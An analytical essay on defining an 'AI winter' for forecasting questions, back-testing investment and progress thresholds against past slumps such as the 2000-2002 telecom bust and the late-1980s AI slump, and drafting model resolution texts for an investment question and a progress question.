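A member votes for a winter if the scores add up to at least 4 and none of them is 0. A majority of three out of five decides the outcome. A downturn must therefore meet every criterion and be extreme on at least one. This makes a fixed rule out of an allowance that the American recession committee makes case by case.

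### The telecom and dot-com bust of 2000 to 2002

The early AI episodes lack the spending figures that exist for the bust after the internet boom, which was not itself an AI winter. Doms, in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (2004), found that listed American telecom companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it by 60%, to $49 billion, by 2002. Venture capital outside health care reached nearly $98 billion in 2000, and Doms's estimates imply that it had fallen by about $82 billion, or 84%, by 2002.

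The telecom companies had built far too much capacity. Odlyzko reports in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* that the capacity of America's long-distance fibre grew about 500-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while demand grew about fourfold. McCarthy calculates in *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us* (2004) that, to justify its spending, the telephone industry must have expected real profits to grow by 8.7% to 10.1% a year, compared with about 3.5% before the surge.

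Yet people went on using the internet more and more.

| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by listed telecom companies | $121 billion | About $91 billion | $49 billion |
| Business investment in all information technology, change during the year | +16.0% | −16.6% | +0.2% |
| Traffic on US internet backbones in December, in terabytes | 20,000 to 35,000 | 40,000 to 70,000 | 80,000 to 140,000 |

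Traffic measures how far a technology has spread. Prices are a rough guide to its quality, because statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in the machines. By Doms's figures, computer prices fell by 21% a year between 1995 and 2000 but by about 11% a year in 2002 and 2003. Progress on this measure was therefore about half as fast as in the late 1990s and about a third slower than in 2000 and 2001. The size of the slowdown depends on which earlier period the analyst picks, as with METR's doubling times.

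The measured size of the bust also depends on the data source. Lightwave's *North American service-provider capital expenditures to rebound in 2003* (2002) covered only wireline companies. It put their spending at $92 billion in 2000 and forecast $53 billion for 2002, a fall of 42%. For 2001, company accounts showed a 25% drop in telecom spending, while the government's survey showed a 7% drop. Doms suspected that the government's figure was much too small.

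The choice of price index matters even more. Businesses spent the same number of dollars on information technology in 2002 as in 1999, but they bought 30% more technology because prices had fallen. Adjusting for technology prices would have hidden much of the bust in spending, so the investment definition adjusts for general inflation instead.

### What each definition would have said

The table applies the definitions to six episodes. For 2000 to 2002, it uses telecom spending, venture capital and all investment in information technology in place of the three AI series, and traffic and computer prices in place of the two capability measures. The panel's verdicts are guesses made with hindsight that a real panel would not have.

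| Episode | Investment | Progress | Both | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, from 1966 | Data missing | Data missing | Data missing | No: one branch of AI |
| 1974 to 1980 | Data missing | Data missing | Data missing | Could go either way |
| From 1987 | Undecided: data missing | No, on one rough measure | No | Probably yes |
| Telecom and dot-com, 2000 to 2002 | Yes | No | No | Probably yes |
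| 2022 to 2023 | No | No | No | Probably no |
| Late 2026 | No | No | No | Not due until mid-2028 |

For the 1970s, the only usable series is spending on basic research at DARPA's computing office, which fell from about 60% of a flat budget to 42%. This 30% drop, before adjusting for inflation, meets the threshold. But the definition requires two series, and this one covers all of computing, not just AI. A panel would have to decide whether the cuts went beyond one agency. Members who thought so would score the episode 1, 1 and 2 and vote "yes". Others might score diffusion at 0 because, as Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM, nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977.

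The slump that began in 1987 should be easier to judge, but the two best counts of federal spending on AI research are hard to compare. The Commerce Department released its *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* in August 1994, according to *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector* (Charles, 1995). It put spending at about $150 million a year between 1989 and 1994. The National Research Council's totals for 1988 are $274 million with Strategic Computing and $159 million without it, so spending fell by either 45% or 6%, depending on which total is used. Strategic Computing was still spending close to $100 million in 1990, so much of the larger fall is probably due to the two counts including different programs.

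By contrast, the Commerce Department found that vendors' revenue from AI products more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, although four listed vendors lost $106 million on sales of $473 million over those six years. The investment definition can't confirm the best-known AI winter, because one series is unclear, another rose and there is no total for private investment. The department had the same difficulty at the time and called the statistical tracking of AI "inadequate".

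The progress definition does not count that period as a winter because it requires both measures to slow, and the only available measure, the vocabulary of speech-recognition systems, grew faster in the 1990s than before. A fairer test would include work done under other names. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that people were more likely to call the revival of neural networks "machine learning" than AI.

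In 2022 and 2023, private AI investment fell by 28% in nominal dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 12% between 2021 and 2023, so the inflation-adjusted fall was 36%, which meets the threshold. But the cloud companies' reported spending was roughly level in 2023, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose in both years. Because only one series was down, the definition does not count this period as an AI winter.

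### Changing the threshold

The next table applies the investment definition with different thresholds for the size of the fall. It leaves out the first two episodes, which have too little data to test any threshold.

| Episode and series | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1987 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2000 to 2002, with Doms's telecom figures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2000 to 2002, with Lightwave's telecom figures | Yes | Yes | No |
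| 2022 to 2023, with the three series proposed here | No | No | No |
| 2022 to 2023, with private investment, mergers and all corporate investment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Late 2026 | No | No | No |

The choice of data series changes the result more often than the choice of threshold does. Total corporate investment includes both private investment and mergers, so the three series are not independent tests. After adjusting for inflation, mergers had fallen by 58% by 2023 and total corporate investment by just over 50%. A rule that used these three series would have classified the period of excitement over ChatGPT as a winter, even with the strictest threshold.

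These results don't prove that 30% is the right threshold. Only three of the six episodes have enough data for a firm verdict on investment, and one of those three was not about AI. A random rule would match all three verdicts one time in eight, and someone who tried eight such rules would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one that matched them all. Anyone who writes a definition today also knows how these episodes turned out, so the back-test can expose a bad definition but can't show that one that passes will work next time.

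### Weak points

The investment definition is slow to register a fall that follows a boom. Suppose that quarterly spending rises from $133 billion to $155 billion, $180 billion and $210 billion, which is close to the cloud companies' recent growth, then halves to $105 billion and stays there. Over the next four quarters, the four-quarter total is 4%, 12%, 23% and 38% below its peak. Because the definition requires a second quarter below the threshold, it would be met about 15 months after the cut, and confirming this would take another month or two while the companies publish their accounts. With a 50% threshold, it would never be met, even though quarterly spending had halved.

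This definition would also miss a long, shallow slump, such as a 25% fall that lasted five years. Companies could manipulate it most easily by leasing, which lowers reported capital expenditure. A company wanting to hide a cutback could instead bring purchases forward. Requiring two data series limits how much one company can distort the result.

Any threshold set relative to the recent pace, including the progress definition's, can be met while AI is still improving very quickly. If METR's time horizon slowed from 3.3 doublings a year to 1.5, that would count as a winter, even though the horizon would grow almost fivefold over those 18 months. "Slowdown" would describe this more accurately in a question's title.

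The tests could also become inadequate before progress stalls. At half the recent pace, the horizon would grow from 27 hours now to about 150 hours in 18 months, or nearly four weeks of full-time work. If METR can't measure tasks that long, its record score will stop rising, which will look like a winter. Companies could create the same impression by holding back their best models, or hide a real slowdown by using more computing power for each answer. Determining whether a winter has occurred takes 18 months, plus perhaps three more for testing.

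Usage figures can be an unreliable alternative to benchmarks because the people who supply them often have something to sell. In September 2000 an executive at UUNET, which ran one of the largest internet networks, said that usage had doubled every three months for five years, which is 16-fold growth each year. Odlyzko's estimates show traffic doubling roughly once a year by then.

Requiring both investment and progress to fall gives the fewest false alarms but misses the most winters. On the evidence above, it would not have counted the slump that began in 1987. Someone who wanted the question to resolve "no" would only have to prevent one of the two conditions from being met. This definition is also the slowest to resolve. If investment fell first and progress slowed two years later, the question would resolve about three and three-quarter years after investment began to fall.

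A panel can use evidence that a formula doesn't include, which matters most when a data source has closed. But besides rules for scoring, its members need rules for deciding whether two declines belong to the same winter. DARPA's spending on AI fell in the late 1980s, partly recovered for 1991 and then fell again, so a panel would have had to decide whether this was one winter or two. The NBER considers how long and how strong the recovery between two downturns was, so it counted those of 1980 and 1981 separately.

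Panels are also open to pressure from people with money at stake. *When prediction markets fail*, a post on the blog of the investment firm a16z crypto, argues that human committees struggle to resist manipulation and to look neutral when they handle many questions, and it proposes language models as judges. That would be awkward here, because the companies that make the leading models have a large financial interest in whether there is an AI winter. A panel's verdict would arrive 18 to 30 months after the slump began, depending on the month it began.

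### Whether the cause should matter

Investment or progress could fall for reasons that have little to do with whether AI works. A question can ignore the reason or exclude certain causes. Wording that ignores the reason might be "The question resolves 'yes' if the figures meet the criteria, whatever the reason." Wording that excludes certain causes might be "The question resolves 'no' if the fall results mainly from a recession, a war, export controls or a deliberate pause." The second version is harder to resolve because someone has to judge whether the fall resulted "mainly" from those causes.

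| Cause | Neutral wording | Excluding wording | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| General recession | "Yes" if spending falls far enough | "No" | Whether the AI bust caused the recession |
| War over Taiwan | "Yes" if lost chip supplies cut spending or progress | "No" | Whether demand was already falling |
| Chip controls | "Yes" only if worldwide figures fall far enough | "No" | Whether the controls or weak demand cut sales |
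| Deliberate pause | "Yes" if progress slows by more than half | "No" | Whether the pause was deliberate enough |

The bust of 2000 to 2002 shows why excluding recessions is hard. The American economy was in recession in 2001, so a strict arbiter might have ruled that the collapse in technology spending didn't count. But McCarthy concluded that the fall in investment, particularly in information technology, was a major factor behind that recession. The exclusion would have thrown out a technology bust because it was large enough to damage the rest of the economy. AI spending is now large enough that this could happen again.

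One Manifold question is whether humans will deliberately cause an AI winter. A trader asked its creator how it would resolve if China invaded Taiwan partly to slow American technology, and the loss of Taiwan's chip industry then led to a winter. The creator replied that this might count, but that traders should not be confident about the ruling, because it would require deciding "how deliberate is deliberate enough". The creator's other answers were clearer. Regulation in one country would count if it halted progress worldwide, but a pause by three leading laboratories would not count if their rivals kept improving. A winter that AI systems caused on their own would not count either.

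Metaculus wants everyone to understand beforehand which outcomes a question includes, and a rule that depends on motives makes that almost impossible. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that the figures will meet the criteria, and thinks one of the four excluded causes would be present in half of those cases. The forecast is 20% if the question ignores causes, but could be anywhere from 10% to 20% if it excludes those four, depending on how often the arbiter blames the excluded cause.

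A deliberate pause is the strongest candidate for exclusion from the definition of an AI winter, because people would probably pause AI because it was becoming too capable rather than because it was disappointing them. The idea had serious support in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

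Amodei's plan alone would probably not trigger the progress definition. Even if all progress stopped for 90 days, that would be only 16% of an 18-month period. Three such waits would take up 49%, just short of half. A full year's pause would take up two thirds and would trigger the definition.

Wording that doesn't specify a cause is better for questions about both investment and progress. A collapse would hurt lenders, builders and employees whatever its cause, and two people with the same records can agree on whether it happened. Companion questions can cover the circumstances without requiring anyone to judge motives. Examples are whether the NBER dated a recession that overlapped with the fall, and whether a law stopped the leading companies from training stronger models for at least 180 days.

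A bettor who wants to know only whether the technology has reached its limits could go further and void the main question if such a law was in force. This condition depends on a public, dated event, so nobody has to decide why progress slowed.

### A model question about investment

The text below turns the investment definition into a complete question. It uses American venture capital for the private series because those figures come out every quarter and because American companies received most of the world's private AI investment in 2025.

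> Will at least two of three measures of AI investment fall 30% below their peaks for two consecutive quarters between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030? Measure A is cash purchases of property and equipment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle combined. Measure B is Nvidia's data-centre revenue from customers other than the largest cloud companies. Both come from the companies' quarterly reports. If Nvidia stops publishing that split, B becomes its total data-centre revenue for every quarter. Measure C is venture capital invested in American AI and machine-learning companies, from the PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor. If that report stops giving the figure, C comes from CB Insights for every quarter. The resolver divides each quarter's figure by the average US consumer price index (CPI-U) for the months published in that quarter, adds up the latest four quarters, and compares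 the total with the highest such total since the four quarters that ended in December 2025. A company's quarter belongs to the calendar quarter that contains most of its days. The question resolves "yes" if the same two measures are at least 30% below their peaks at the end of two consecutive quarters, both of which must start and end between the dates above. The reason for the fall does not matter. A and B use figures as first published. For C, every quarter's figure comes from the release published two quarters after the quarter under test. The resolver saves a dated copy of each source. If one measure has no source left, both of the others must meet the condition. If two have none, and the question has not already resolved "yes", it is void. Otherwise it resolves "no" on 30 September 2031 if the condition has not been met. Anyone with money on the question may object within 14 days of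 the resolver's answer. Three judges, named on the question page before it opens, then decide by majority within 60 days and publish their reasons. None of them may hold AI shares or a bet on the question. They may interpret the sources but not change the thresholds. If a judge withdraws, the first available person on a published list of substitutes takes over.

The two-quarter wait for measure C gives the database time to add deals that companies report late. The text has no middle zone around 30% because two of the three measures come from company accounts, which rarely change much after publication.

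### A model question about progress

The progress question needs more protection against missing data because it depends on data from two small organisations. If the earlier pace is 14 index points and 3.3 doublings a year, the question resolves "yes" only if the gain over 18 months is less than 10.5 points and less than 2.5 doublings.

> Will progress in public AI models slow by more than half over an 18-month period between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030? The two measures of progress are the highest score of any public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the longest 50% time horizon that METR has estimated for any public model, counted in doublings. A model becomes public on the first day that any member of the public can pay to use it or download it. The test dates are 30 June and 31 December in 2028, 2029 and 2030. For each date, the recent pace is the gain over the previous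 18 months divided by 1.5, and the earlier pace is the gain over the 24 months before that divided by 2. The question resolves "yes" if the recent pace is less than half the earlier pace on both measures at the same test date, whatever the reason for the slowdown. Scores come from copies of the two sources that the resolver saves 90 days after each test date, including scores for models that were public by the test date but scored afterwards. Revisions after the copy do not count. If either organisation stops publishing, or states that its tests can no longer measure the best public models, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index replaces its measure. One version of that index must cover all 42 months, or that test date has no result. The question resolves "no" on 30 April 2031 if all six dates have results and none gives a "yes". If any date has no result and no other date gives a "yes",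 the question is void. Anyone with money on the question may object within 14 days of the resolver's answer. Three judges, named on the question page before it opens, decide by majority within 60 days and publish their reasons. None may work for an AI company, Epoch AI, METR or Artificial Analysis, or hold a bet on the question. They may correct errors of arithmetic and decide whether a model was public, but they may not substitute their own view of how fast AI is improving. If a judge withdraws, the first available name on a published list of substitutes takes over.
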